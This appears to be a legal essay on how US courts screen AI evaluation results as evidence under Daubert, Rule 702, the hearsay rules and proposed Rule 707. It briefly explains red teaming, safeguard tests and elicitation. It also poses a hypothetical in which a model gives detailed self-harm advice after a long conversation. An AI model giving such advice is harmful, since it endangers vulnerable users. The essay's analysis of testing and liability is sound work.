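# AI evaluation results as expert evidence in US courts under the Daubert standard

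## How US courts screen expert evidence, and what AI evaluations are

In US courts, a judge decides whether an expert's method is reliable enough for a jury to hear the expert's opinion. Federal courts do this under Federal Rule of Evidence 702. Lawyers usually call the screening the Daubert standard, after *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, the 1993 Supreme Court decision that gave it its modern form. Most of the law developed in cases involving drugs, chemicals, vehicle parts and forensic laboratories. AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, are a new kind of evidence for it. Developers run evaluations before releasing a model and publish some of the results. If someone later sues over harm that the model caused or contributed to, the developer may offer those results to show that it tested with care. The plaintiff may argue that the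 testing was careless, using the same results or pointing to tests that the developer skipped.

A common claim in such a suit is negligence. The plaintiff must prove four elements: the defendant owed a duty to take reasonable care; the defendant breached that duty by falling short of the standard of care, meaning what a reasonable developer would have done in the circumstances; the breach caused the injury; and the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates. The details depend on state law, including whether a failure to test can be a wrong in itself. Evaluation results are mostly relevant to breach. They can also be relevant to causation, for instance if the model readily gave, in testing, the kind of answer the plaintiff blames for the injury.

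### From Frye to Kumho Tire

Before 1993, most American courts admitted evidence from a new technique only if scientists in the relevant field generally accepted it. The test came from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the exclusion of lie-detector evidence because the technique lacked that acceptance. *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), a chapter in the National Academies' reference manual on scientific evidence for judges, says a trial judge applying *Frye* could "essentially count heads". Rule 702 took effect in 1975 without mentioning *Frye*, and courts disagreed for eighteen years over whether the old test still applied.

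The plaintiffs in *Daubert* blamed their birth defects on Bendectin, an anti-nausea drug their mothers took during pregnancy. Their experts relied on animal studies, the drug's chemical structure and a new analysis of existing epidemiological data. The trial judge excluded their testimony because the field did not generally accept those methods as proof of causation, and ruled for the manufacturer. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected general acceptance as the sole test. It read the reference to scientific "knowledge" in Rule 702 as requiring judges to find testimony reliable as well as relevant before admitting it.

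The Court then listed what are now called the Daubert factors: whether the technique has been or could be tested; whether it has been peer reviewed and published; its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use; and whether the relevant scientific community accepts it. The list is not exhaustive, and no single factor is decisive. Relevance includes what the Court called fit, meaning that the testimony must bear on a question the jury has to decide. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting on the judge's new role, objected that the majority was turning judges into "amateur scientists".

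When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, the court rejected the experts again. They had prepared their research for the lawsuit, nobody had peer reviewed it, and they had not explained their method. The court reasoned that when scientists do research independently of litigation, that independence is some evidence that the research is sound. Experts without such research must explain exactly how they reached their conclusions and point to an objective source, such as a journal article, that supports their method. By analogy, evaluations that a developer ran before release should start with an advantage over tests that a plaintiff's expert devises after the injury. It is hard to say how large that advantage should be, because a company testing a product it is about to sell also has an interest in the results.

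In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court applied the *Daubert* standard to facts for the first time. Robert Joiner blamed his lung cancer on polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals. His experts cited four epidemiological studies and a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer. Two of the four epidemiological studies did not suggest a link, the third concerned a particular mineral oil, and the people in the fourth had been exposed to many other possible carcinogens. The Court upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude the experts, explaining that a judge need not admit an opinion connected to the data only by the expert's own word (*ipse dixit*).

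Justice Stevens, dissenting on this point, objected that the majority had assessed the studies one at a time when the experts had relied on all of them together. His objection would matter to an AI developer whose safety conclusion rests on many tests, none of them decisive alone. *Joiner* also held that an appeals court can reverse a ruling admitting or excluding an expert only for abuse of discretion. Two trial judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same AI evaluation, and both rulings could be upheld.

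*Kumho Tire Co. v. Carmichael* (1999) held that judges must screen technical and experience-based expert testimony as well as scientific testimony, using whichever Daubert factors suit the field. In that case, a tire-failure analyst proposed to testify that a defect had caused a blowout. He had ruled out under-inflation with a four-factor test of his own, although some of the factors pointed to it. The Court upheld his exclusion and said that an expert must show "the same level of intellectual rigor" in court as practitioners show at work. Even if a perfume tester can tell 140 odors apart at a sniff, for example, a judge may ask whether others in the trade would recognize the tester's preparation as sound. Judges must therefore screen expert testimony about AI evaluations whether the work counts as science, engineering or a practical skill at breaking chatbots.

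### Rule 702 since December 2023

The present text, in the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023), allows a qualified expert to testify if the party offering the testimony shows the judge that each of these is more likely than not:

- (a) the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury to understand the evidence or to settle a fact in dispute;
- (b) the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data;
- (c) reliable principles and methods produced it;
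- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case.

The rulemakers added parts (b) to (d) in 2000 to write the three Supreme Court decisions into the rule. The amendment of December 2023 added the words "more likely than not" and reworded part (d), which had required only that the expert apply the method reliably. Judges now examine the opinion itself and whether it goes further than the method can support.

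Neither change was formally new law, but many judges had been treating a thin factual basis, or a sloppy application of a good method, as a question of weight, leaving cross-examination to expose the flaw and jurors to discount the testimony. Daniel Capra, the reporter for the committee that drafted the change, describes this history in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024). *Daubert* had described cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, and judges who preferred a lenient rule quoted that phrase but ignored the word "admissible".

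The other half of the amendment began with forensic science. In 2016 Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic evidence for the president's science advisers, called Capra to ask for standards that would stop experts from overstating what a comparison of samples could prove. Capra drafted a separate rule requiring empirical studies to show that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate. The committee rejected it, partly because nobody could say exactly which methods counted as forensic. It also rejected an express ban on overstatement, which the Justice Department opposed and some members feared would lead lawyers to argue over minor points of wording. As a compromise, the committee reworded part (d).

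The committee's official note goes further than the rule's text. It advises judges to get an estimate of a forensic method's error rate where possible, and it warns forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when the method is subjective. The note does not mention AI, but the same reasoning easily applies to it. If an expert reports that a model failed a set of laboratory-planning tasks, and then tells the jury that the model could not have helped anyone build a weapon, the second claim is much larger than the first, and part (d) requires the judge to ask whether the tasks support it. The note also limits how strict judges should be. They should not "nitpick", and the party offering the expert has to show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct.

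Two appeals court decisions from 2025 show how courts now screen expert evidence. Both courts formally applied the older text because the trial judges had ruled before the amendment took effect, but they treated the amendment as clarifying existing law.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Engilis v. Monsanto Company* (2025), Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer. His expert, an oncologist, used the standard technique of listing every plausible cause and ruling them out one by one. The oncologist ruled out obesity based on a fact sheet of uncertain origin. At the hearing, Monsanto's lawyers produced medical records showing a body mass index above 30, and he conceded that he could not say whether Engilis was obese. He then testified that obesity does not cause this kind of cancer, citing his clinical experience and an article he had found on Google the night before. None of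 this was in his report. The appeals court upheld the expert's exclusion and corrected some of its own earlier language by stating that there is no presumption in favor of admitting an expert. This can be reconciled with the committee's 2000 note, which observed that judges rarely rejected experts, because the note described past outcomes and the court stated a rule about who bears the burden.

In the patent case *EcoFactor, Inc. v. Google LLC* (2025), the Federal Circuit reviewed a jury award of about $20 million to EcoFactor over Google's Nest thermostats. EcoFactor's damages expert had testified that three other companies had agreed to pay a certain royalty per unit. The three licenses recorded only that EcoFactor believed the rate was reasonable, and two of them stated that the lump sum was not a royalty. The expert's other support was EcoFactor's chief executive, who had seen no sales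 figures. The court, sitting with ten judges, ordered a new trial on damages, with two judges dissenting on that point. Judge Reyna, one of the two, accused the majority of replacing a question about the trial judge's discretion with one about contract interpretation.

Both decisions depended on part (b), and in both the judges considered only what the expert had relied on, not other helpful material in the record. An AI expert could easily make the same mistake by citing a developer's headline score without the protocol. The protocol is the full record of how the testers ran the evaluation, including the tasks, prompts, settings, model version, scoring and stopping rules. By analogy with *EcoFactor*, the other side could argue that the expert has taken an interested party's word for the fact that matters most.

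### From expert report to ruling

In a federal civil case the work starts with a written report, in which the expert sets out every opinion, the reasons for it and the data behind it. Opposing lawyers then question the expert under oath in a deposition. If they find a weakness, they file a motion to exclude, often alongside a motion for summary judgment, which asks the judge to decide the case without a trial. If nobody objects, the judge need not rule on reliability at all. (A separate proposal, Rule 707, deals with machine output that a party offers with no expert.)

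The judge may decide from written submissions or hold a hearing at which the expert testifies. In *Engilis*, the trial judge excluded the oncologist without a hearing, then reconsidered, heard him testify and excluded him again. Either way, the judge must rule on whether the testimony is admissible. The National Academies give the example of *McClain v. Metabolife* (2005), in which a trial judge heard two witnesses on pharmacology and chemistry, did not "pretend to know enough" to exclude them, and let both testify before the jury. The appeals court held that the judge had abdicated the duty to screen their testimony. A judge who finds the testing of language models hard to understand has the same duty.

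A court can also exclude only part of an expert's evidence. In Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) excluded one of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's four opinions about AI and its risks, but not the other three.

Exclusion often ends a case because the plaintiff has to prove every element, and on a technical element the expert's testimony may be the only evidence. Engilis had no other proof that Roundup had caused his cancer, so Monsanto won without a trial. The defendants in *Daubert* and *Joiner* won the same way. The Washington Legal Foundation's *Class Certification and Rule 702* (2026), a paper that takes the defendants' side, describes two recent technology cases. In one, Facebook users argued that honest competition would have forced Meta to pay them about $5 a month for their data. The judge excluded their economist's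 theory as speculative; the users could not sue as a class, and Meta later won summary judgment. In the other, iPhone customers lost their class status after the judge excluded the expert who was to match payment records to people. The judge found that his method failed on testability, peer review, error rate and general acceptance, and also objected that it was a "black box". Both cases were on appeal in August 2026.

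Losing an expert hurts a defendant less than a plaintiff. If the judge excludes a developer's evaluation expert, the developer loses one way of showing it took care, but the plaintiff still has to prove that the developer was careless.

### State courts apply other tests

Federal courts apply Rule 702 even when a claim arises under state law, as the claims in *Engilis* did under Florida law. A state court hearing an identical claim applies its own state's test. Many states have moved close to *Daubert*, but California and New York have not adopted it. Most of the injury suits over ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, are in California state court.

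California has two tests. The general one comes from *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants sued over a failed clinical study and claimed as much as $1.2 billion in lost profits. Its expert reached that figure by comparing the company with the industry's largest firms. The state's supreme court upheld the expert's exclusion. Under *Sargon*, a California judge must exclude an opinion if it rests on material that experts could not reasonably rely on, if that material does not support the reasoning, or if the opinion is speculative. The court drew on *Joiner*, so the "analytical gap" objection is also valid in California.

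The second test applies only to new scientific techniques. It comes from *People v. Kelly* (1976), a voiceprint identification case, and requires general acceptance in the relevant scientific community, a qualified witness, and proof that the testers followed correct procedures in the case at hand. California's supreme court kept this test after *Daubert*. New York also keeps *Frye* for novel science, and its judges ask separately whether the expert has laid a proper foundation. In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), a gas station worker with leukemia lost because his experts had not adequately shown how much benzene he had breathed.

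These tests differ little from Rule 702 when the objection is that an expert has stretched the data. The outcomes could differ for a new evaluation that is good but little known. Suppose a test has solid validation data and a measured error rate, but only a handful of laboratories use it. A federal judge could admit it. A New York judge could exclude it because the field has not yet accepted it, and so could a California judge who classed it as a new scientific technique. A popular benchmark with a high error rate could pass New York's general acceptance test but fail in federal court, although the New York judge might still exclude it for lack of foundation.

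Much in the ChatGPT suits may depend on how a California judge classifies an evaluation. If it is ordinary expert opinion, *Sargon* applies and *Kelly* does not. California courts have tended to reserve *Kelly* for techniques that could strike jurors as infallible, and a percentage from an automated testing program might well look that way. Under *Kelly*, a published appeals decision that a technique has won general acceptance normally controls later trials until the science changes, so one ruling could settle that point for the whole state. A single ruling is less likely to settle it in federal court, because appeals courts there defer to trial judges.

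### The kinds of AI evaluation

Developers want to know both what a model can do and what it will do when asked. These can differ, since a model that could explain how to make a poison may reliably refuse to.

The simplest test of ability is a capability benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, scored by the percentage the model answers correctly. When answers are open-ended, another language model, called an LLM grader, often scores them. An agent task gives the model tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and a goal that takes many steps to reach, such as breaking into a practice computer. A dangerous capability evaluation is a test, in any format, of an ability that could seriously help someone cause severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack.

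An uplift study compares how well one group of people does a task with a model's help and how well another group does it without that help. The design is close to that of a drug trial, so judges who have handled pharmaceutical cases would find it the most familiar of these methods.

Red teaming tests how a model behaves when people or programs try to make it act harmfully. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the harmful output sought. A safeguard test measures the protections around a model, such as its trained refusals or a filter that blocks dangerous requests, often by running a set of known attacks against them. In practice the two overlap because red teamers spend much of their time attacking safeguards.

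In these tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model completes a dangerous task once, it can do the task, at least under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have done too little to bring the ability out. Evaluators call the work of bringing out an ability elicitation, and it includes better prompts, tools, further training and repeated attempts. A developer will usually want to rely on failures to argue that testing gave no sign of danger. Under Rule 702, the developer would then bear the burden of showing that its elicitation was good enough for a failure to suggest that the model lacks the ability.

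Developers report most of this in a system card, the document that describes a model's evaluations at release. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 card for its model Claude Opus 4.6 reports a score of about 100% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, and 66% on CyberGym, in which the model has to reproduce known software flaws. On Cybench, the model had thirty attempts at each challenge and needed to succeed only once, while on CyberGym it had a single attempt. A jury would need an expert to explain this difference before it could compare the two scores. Anthropic also reported that the model had saturated its cyber tests, meaning that they had become too easy to track further progress. A near-perfect score is decent evidence of the least a model can do, but nothing in the test would support an expert's opinion about the most it can do.

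## How evaluation results get before a jury

The people who write a system card rarely testify about it. If a party offers the card to prove that its contents are true, it is hearsay, because it is a statement made outside the trial. Federal Rule of Evidence 802 excludes hearsay unless another rule allows it, mainly because a lawyer cannot cross-examine a document. Even if a hearsay exception applies, a judge may still want proof under Rule 702 that the testers' method was reliable.

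### The developer's words, used against it

Plaintiffs can get evaluation results before a jury most easily, because under Rule 801(d)(2) a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. For a company, this includes statements by people authorized to speak for it, statements it has adopted as true, and statements employees make about their work while employed there. A plaintiff could therefore use a company's system card, a safety blog post, or an engineer's message complaining that testers had only a week.

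The speaker does not need first-hand knowledge. In *Mahlandt v. Wild Canid Survival & Research Center* (1978), an employee who kept the center's wolf at his home left a note saying that the wolf had bitten a child, though he had not seen the incident. The appeals court held that the note was admissible against the center.

Results from outside testers are harder to get admitted. If a developer presents an outside laboratory's finding as its own conclusion, it has probably adopted the finding. If it only reports what the laboratory found, there are two layers of hearsay, and the plaintiff needs a ground for admitting each.

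The developer cannot use Rule 801(d)(2) to admit its own card, because the rule covers only statements offered against the party that made them. Otherwise a company could publish a flattering account of its own care and put it before the jury with no author to question. But if the plaintiff introduces part of a card, such as a failed test, Rule 106 lets the developer add whatever else the jury ought in fairness to consider at the same time, which would likely include a retest. Since December 2023, the developer can do this even over a hearsay objection.

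Courts disagree about whether technical opinions in these statements must satisfy the rules for experts. The drafters' original note to Rule 801(d)(2) calls for "generous treatment" and says that such statements have traditionally been free of the restrictions on opinion evidence. The Second Circuit took the same approach before the federal rules existed, holding in *Pekelis v. Transcontinental & Western Air* (1951) that an airline's internal crash reports, including their conclusions, were admissible against it. But in *Aliotta v. National Railroad Passenger Corp.* (2003), the Seventh Circuit reasoned that employees are likely to know their employer's business well but are not necessarily reliable scientists, so their scientific opinions must also satisfy the rules for experts. Under *Aliotta*, a plaintiff could use a card's statement that the model completed 12 of 20 tasks but would need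 to defend the card's conclusion that the model could help a novice build a weapon. I think the older approach is a better fit for AI developers' statements, since a company that published a conclusion about its own product is in a poor position to call the method unreliable.

### A former executive's posts

The employment condition matters for AI companies because some of their best-known critics spoke out after leaving. In *Musk v. Altman*, the suit over OpenAI's change into a for-profit business, Elon Musk wanted to use a former OpenAI executive's social media posts of May 17, 2024 about why he left. The Northern District of California ruled in March 2026 that the posts were hearsay. Musk argued that he was offering them to show that he had no reason to discover OpenAI's commercial turn sooner, not to prove that what they said was true. His argument bore on whether he had sued in time.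 The judge found the posts irrelevant to that point because Musk had already said that he concluded in 2023 that OpenAI had turned commercial, and hired lawyers that year.

The order does not name the executive. The date and subject match a thread by Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems. He wrote in the thread that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the ChatGPT injury suits, appears to quote the same thread. Plaintiffs may put hearsay in a complaint because it contains only allegations, but at trial they would probably face the same objection Musk did. The judge did not discuss Rule 801(d)(2), though the executive's departure would explain why it could not help Musk. Messages the executive sent at work before leaving would be much easier to admit.

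Plaintiffs could also call him as a witness. In the same order, the judge excluded a *Wall Street Journal* article about Sam Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive, including passages quoted to a former director in her deposition. The judge allowed two former directors to testify about an *Economist* article they had written. A post may become even more useful if the witness who wrote it contradicts it on the stand. Jurors have often been allowed to use a witness's earlier inconsistent statements only to judge credibility. An amendment to Rule 801(d)(1)(A) would let them also treat such statements by any testifying witness as evidence that they are true. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025), the group of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, expected the amendment to take effect on December 1, 2026, subject to final approvals.

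California's state courts are stricter than federal courts about admitting employees' statements against their employer. They generally require that the speaker had authority to speak for the company, so a federal court in San Francisco could admit an engineer's message that a state court in the same city would exclude.

### Business records

A developer that wants to introduce its own test results can try Rule 803(6), the hearsay exception for business records, which either side can use. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at about the time of the events. The company must have kept the record in the course of regular business and made such records as a regular practice. A records custodian can establish all this with a written certificate. The other side can then keep the record out by showing that its source, or the way the company prepared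 it, makes it untrustworthy.

Raw test logs fit the business records exception well. If a developer runs the same tests on every candidate model and automatically stores the transcripts, it has a routine record made at the time. A system card fits less well because the company writes it afterwards for the public, including customers and regulators. The leading case on records made for purposes outside routine business is *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), in which a railroad offered a statement about a crossing accident from its engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court upheld the statement's exclusion because such reports were mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". By analogy, a developer would have trouble getting an evaluation admitted if it commissioned the evaluation after receiving a complaint. Even with a routine evaluation, a plaintiff could argue that the company ran several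 versions and recorded the best one.

Rule 803(6) covers recorded opinions and diagnoses as well as facts, but the records it covers are only "not excluded by the rule against hearsay", and other rules can still exclude them. A developer could use the exception to prove that a model refused a certain request on a certain date. If the developer also wants the jury to accept the card's conclusion that the model gives no serious help with biological weapons, the judge will probably ask for an expert who can defend that conclusion under Rule 702.

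### Findings of government evaluators

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests AI models, sometimes before release and under voluntary agreements with developers. Either side in a civil case could offer CAISI's findings under Rule 803(8), which admits a public office's factual findings from a legally authorized investigation unless the opponent shows they are untrustworthy.

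The Supreme Court read "factual findings" in the public-records exception broadly in *Beech Aircraft Corp. v. Rainey* (1988). A Navy training plane had crashed, killing the instructor and her student, and their spouses sued the companies that made and serviced it. The defendants offered a Navy investigator's report that named pilot error as the most probable cause. The Court held that the exception covers conclusions and opinions as long as they rest on a factual investigation and are trustworthy. For judging trustworthiness, it pointed to four factors listed by the rule's drafters: how soon the investigation took place, the investigator's skill, whether there was a hearing, and whether the investigator had a motive to favor one side.

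This route has a big advantage over calling an expert, because the opponent must show that the report is untrustworthy under Rule 803(8), whereas Rule 702 requires the party offering expert testimony to show that it is reliable. Courts usually apply the trustworthiness test to public reports without requiring a full Rule 702 showing. The opponent can still cite the weaknesses it would raise against an expert, such as poor elicitation or an unpublished protocol, as reasons to distrust the report. It could also argue that voluntary testing is not a "legally authorized investigation". I doubt this would succeed if testing models is part of the agency's assigned work, because the rule does not require the power to compel testing. No court appears to have ruled on a CAISI finding.

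The form of the document will affect whether it is admitted. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI wanted to show that the attorneys general of California and Delaware had not objected to its restructuring. The judge excluded their press releases as hearsay with no applicable exception. She also excluded a letter of non-objection and a memorandum of understanding, noting that nobody from either office would testify and that Musk could not cross-examine anyone about the negotiations. A CAISI technical report that sets out tests and results is much closer to the Navy report in *Beech* than to those documents. But a short announcement that a model had completed government testing could be excluded as they were.

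Congress can also bar the use of an agency's reports as evidence. A federal statute keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of suits for damages over the accident, so that the board can investigate without being drawn into litigation on either side. If Congress gives an AI regulator investigative powers, developers may well ask for that regulator's reports to be excluded too.

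### Experts who rely on other people's tests

Under Rule 703, an expert may rely on inadmissible material if experts in the field would reasonably rely on that kind of material. An AI researcher retained by either party could therefore use a system card, an outside laboratory's report and published benchmark results in forming an opinion. That opinion must still satisfy Rule 702. The expert may describe the inadmissible sources to the jury only if their value in helping jurors assess the opinion substantially outweighs their prejudicial effect.

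The expert must add some analysis. In *Musk v. Altman*, the judge excluded Stuart Russell's fourth opinion, which cited other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. She quoted an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that an expert cannot be "a conduit or transmitter for testimonial hearsay." An expert on AI evaluations who only read a developer's score into the record and called it alarming would face the same objection. If the expert obtained the transcripts, rescored a sample, checked the prompts and explained what the score meant, the opinion would be the expert's own.

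Evaluations often combine several specialties, and one expert may not be qualified to testify about all of them. In *Dura Automotive Systems v. CTS Corp.* (2002), a groundwater specialist relied on computer models that colleagues at his firm had built to trace contamination in a town's wells, but he could not defend the modeling himself. The Seventh Circuit upheld his exclusion, writing that a scientist may not be "the mouthpiece of a scientist in a different specialty". A machine-learning engineer could testify about how testers prompted a model but might be unable to say whether its answers on growing a virus were correct, so the party may also need a virologist.

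California has a different rule. Since *People v. Sanchez* (2016), an expert may describe the general knowledge of the field even when it comes from hearsay, but may present case-specific facts from hearsay as true only if other evidence proves them or a hearsay exception applies. The state's courts have applied this rule in civil cases too. How language models are usually tested would be general knowledge, but the score of the model the plaintiff used looks specific to the case, so a party would need to prove it separately.

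### Results that show what the developer knew

Suppose an outside tester emails a developer two months before release to say that the model gives detailed advice on self-harm after a long conversation. A plaintiff can offer the email to show that the developer was warned. The email is not hearsay when used this way, because the developer's knowledge of the warning matters whether or not the tester was right. Rule 702 should not apply either, since the jury is not being asked to accept the tester's finding. The judge can instruct jurors to consider the email only as evidence that the developer was warned.

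The plaintiff must show that the warning reached the company in time to act on it, and still needs other evidence that the danger was real. Musk's failure with the executive's posts shows that judges check whether the supposed other purpose matters to the case. Notice clearly matters in a negligence suit, because reasonable care depends partly on what the defendant knew or should have known.

A developer can use the same reasoning in its own defense, offering reassuring results to show what information its managers had when they approved the release. *Musk v. Altman* suggests some caution here as well. OpenAI had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate Altman's dismissal. The judge allowed witnesses to say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation by a prominent firm, because testing that claim would have required a "mini-trial"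 on the investigation. A developer could face this objection if it wants to tell jurors that an independent laboratory cleared its model. Its position would be better than OpenAI's in a suit over careless testing, because the quality of the testing is the main issue there and deserves the court's time.

### Tests and fixes after the injury

Many of the most informative tests will be run after the harm, when people know what to look for. A later test of the same model version can help show what the model could do at the time of the injury. It is much weaker evidence of what the developer should have known, especially if the testers used methods developed after the release.

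If, after an injury, a defendant takes a measure that would have made the injury less likely, Rule 407 also bars the plaintiff from using that measure to prove negligence, a product defect or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of giving plaintiffs evidence. It would normally cover a filter that a developer added after a user's death. The plaintiff could still bring up the filter for another purpose, such as rebutting the developer's claim that no such filter was possible.

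In *Rocky Mountain Helicopters v. Bell Helicopters Textron* (1986), the Tenth Circuit held that Rule 407 did not exclude evidence of tests that a manufacturer ran after a crash, because testing alone does not make anything safer. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, applied the rule more broadly in *Maddox v. City of Los Angeles* (1986), treating a police department's internal investigation of an officer, along with the discipline that followed, as a remedial measure. A developer there could argue that its review after an incident was part of the remedial measure.

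Rule 407 applies only to changes made after the injury, regardless of when the model was released. If a company released a model in January, strengthened its safeguards in June and a user was hurt in July, the rule does not keep the June change from the jury. California's version of the rule is narrower. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's supreme court held that it does not apply to strict liability claims, in which the plaintiff need not prove carelessness.

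### Proposed Rule 707

The hearsay rule covers statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that a location pin and coordinates that Google Earth generated were not hearsay, because a program had placed them without a person's involvement. A party could make the same argument about a score that software produced. If the party called no expert, it might avoid both the hearsay rule and Rule 702.

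The Advisory Committee drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. The version it published in August 2025, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered without an expert and that would have been subject to Rule 702 if it had come from a witness. The court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702(a) to (d). The rule exempted the output of simple scientific instruments. Judge Jesse Furman, the committee's chair, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert relies on AI, but does not clearly apply when the witness only "pressed the button" on a facial recognition program and has no idea how it works. The committee decided not to amend Rule 702 itself because it had just amended it in 2023 and because the rule covers experts of every kind.

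The Justice Department opposed the proposal from the start. According to the law firm Proskauer, the department argued that Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and cast the only vote against publication when the committee approved it 8 to 1 in May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported that lawyers were also skeptical at a hearing on January 15, 2026. One submission in the hearing packet of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) objected that readers would have to translate terms designed for human experts into ones that suit algorithms, and urged the committee to write separate standards for machines.

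Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) opposed the draft on that ground and argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyers' association AAJ (2026) feared that judges would apply the rule to things like map searches, and pointed out that a mercury thermometer, one of the draft note's examples of a simple instrument, is not a machine. Others worried about the cost of hiring technical experts. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often serves the same purpose as expert testimony, and the American Civil Liberties Union told the committee that prosecutors were already using such output without experts.

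On May 7, 2026 the committee agreed on a new draft, which Furman's report sets out:

- (a) The party offering the evidence must establish the same four things that Rule 702 requires.
- (b) It must ordinarily provide an expert to explain how the AI system reliably produced the evidence, although "in exceptional circumstances" the court may accept other proof.
- (c) It must give the other side reasonable notice.
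- (d) The rule does not apply to facts so well established that a judge may accept them without proof.
- (e) "Artificial intelligence" means a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

The committee did not ask to publish this version. It first wanted technology experts to examine the draft and help decide whether the courts needed a rule at all. Proskauer reports that the Standing Committee, which supervises the drafters, sent the proposal back for further study in June. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that a rule in any form was more than three years from taking effect.

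Before the experts met in Boston on October 15, 2026, LCJ, a group that campaigns on court procedure, urged the committee in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration* to ask how a party could challenge AI evidence at trial with no expert to cross-examine. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes the meeting's opening panel, where staff from OpenAI and Meta discussed deepfakes, the subject of a separate draft rule, Rule 901(c). That rule would also cover text, so it could matter if a developer claimed that a plaintiff had fabricated a chat transcript. The committee has not announced a decision to move Rule 707 forward, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027.

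In an article summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026), the legal scholar Jeffrey Bellin instead proposes extending the definition of hearsay to statements by AI, so that a witness could not repeat a chatbot's conclusion unless an exception applied. Furman's report expresses doubt that hearsay law is suitable, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

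### Whether Rule 707 would cover an LLM grader

If the revised draft became law, it would probably cover scores from an LLM grader that a party offered without an expert. A grader that marks an answer as dangerous is making a decision for an objective that people set. The same judgment from a biologist would be expert opinion. In a memo that AAJ quotes, Capra, the committee's reporter, said the rule is meant for machine data that "approximates or replicates human thinking", and grading open-ended answers is a clear example. It is more doubtful that the draft would cover a simple program that checks whether a model chose option C. The 2025 wording would have included the program's output as machine-generated, but the program hardly counts as artificial intelligence under the new definition.

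When a party offers the tested model's answers only to show what the model wrote, they are evidence of how a product behaved, like film of a crash test. They would become the equivalent of expert testimony if the party asked the jury to believe them, for example to accept that a recipe for a toxin would work because the model wrote that it would.

Under the draft note, a developer that relied on an LLM grader would have to address whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce or audit its output, whether independent bodies have evaluated it, and whether the opponent can get access to it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find it unreliable, although validation studies showing a low error rate could make up for this. That exception would be important for language models, whose individual judgments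 are very hard to explain.

The draft has no exception for a party's own statements. A plaintiff who offered a developer's system card without an expert might therefore have to prove that the developer's grader was reliable, using validation data that only the developer has. The plaintiff's best answer would be that the card is the company's own statement about its tests, and that the company chose to vouch for the grader when it published the scores.

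## Whether an evaluation can be tested and repeated

The first Daubert factor is whether a theory or technique "can be (and has been) tested". The Supreme Court took the idea from the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a theory is scientific only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some observation could prove it wrong. Chief Justice Rehnquist wrote in his partial dissent that he did not know what the majority meant by falsifiability, and suspected that some trial judges would not either.

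In practice, this factor requires that evidence be able to contradict the expert's claim and that other people be able to check the method. According to the drafters' 2000 note to Rule 702, the question is whether anyone can challenge the expert's theory "in some objective sense". In *Zenith Electronics v. WH-TV Broadcasting* (2005), the Seventh Circuit rejected a damages expert who had justified his projections by citing his own expertise. The court wrote that someone else using the same data and methods "must be able to replicate the result". Judges also consider whether anyone has done the testing. In *Cummins v. Lyle Industries* (1996), the same court upheld the exclusion of an engineer who proposed a safer design for an industrial press but had never tested it.

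Billauer (2016), in *Admissibility of Scientific Evidence Under Daubert*, argues that Popper's ideas are a poor guide to good science and have led courts to make bad decisions that became precedent. Even if that is true, the ideas suit AI evaluations rather well, because experts will mostly claim either that a model can do something dangerous or that it cannot, and those claims are very different under Popper's logic.

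### "Can" and "cannot"

One genuine success proves that a model can do something, even if later attempts fail. An expert can make this claim easy to check by specifying the test protocol, for example by testifying that a particular version of the model, given particular tools and a particular prompt, broke into a practice computer in four out of ten runs. The other side's expert can then run the same test.

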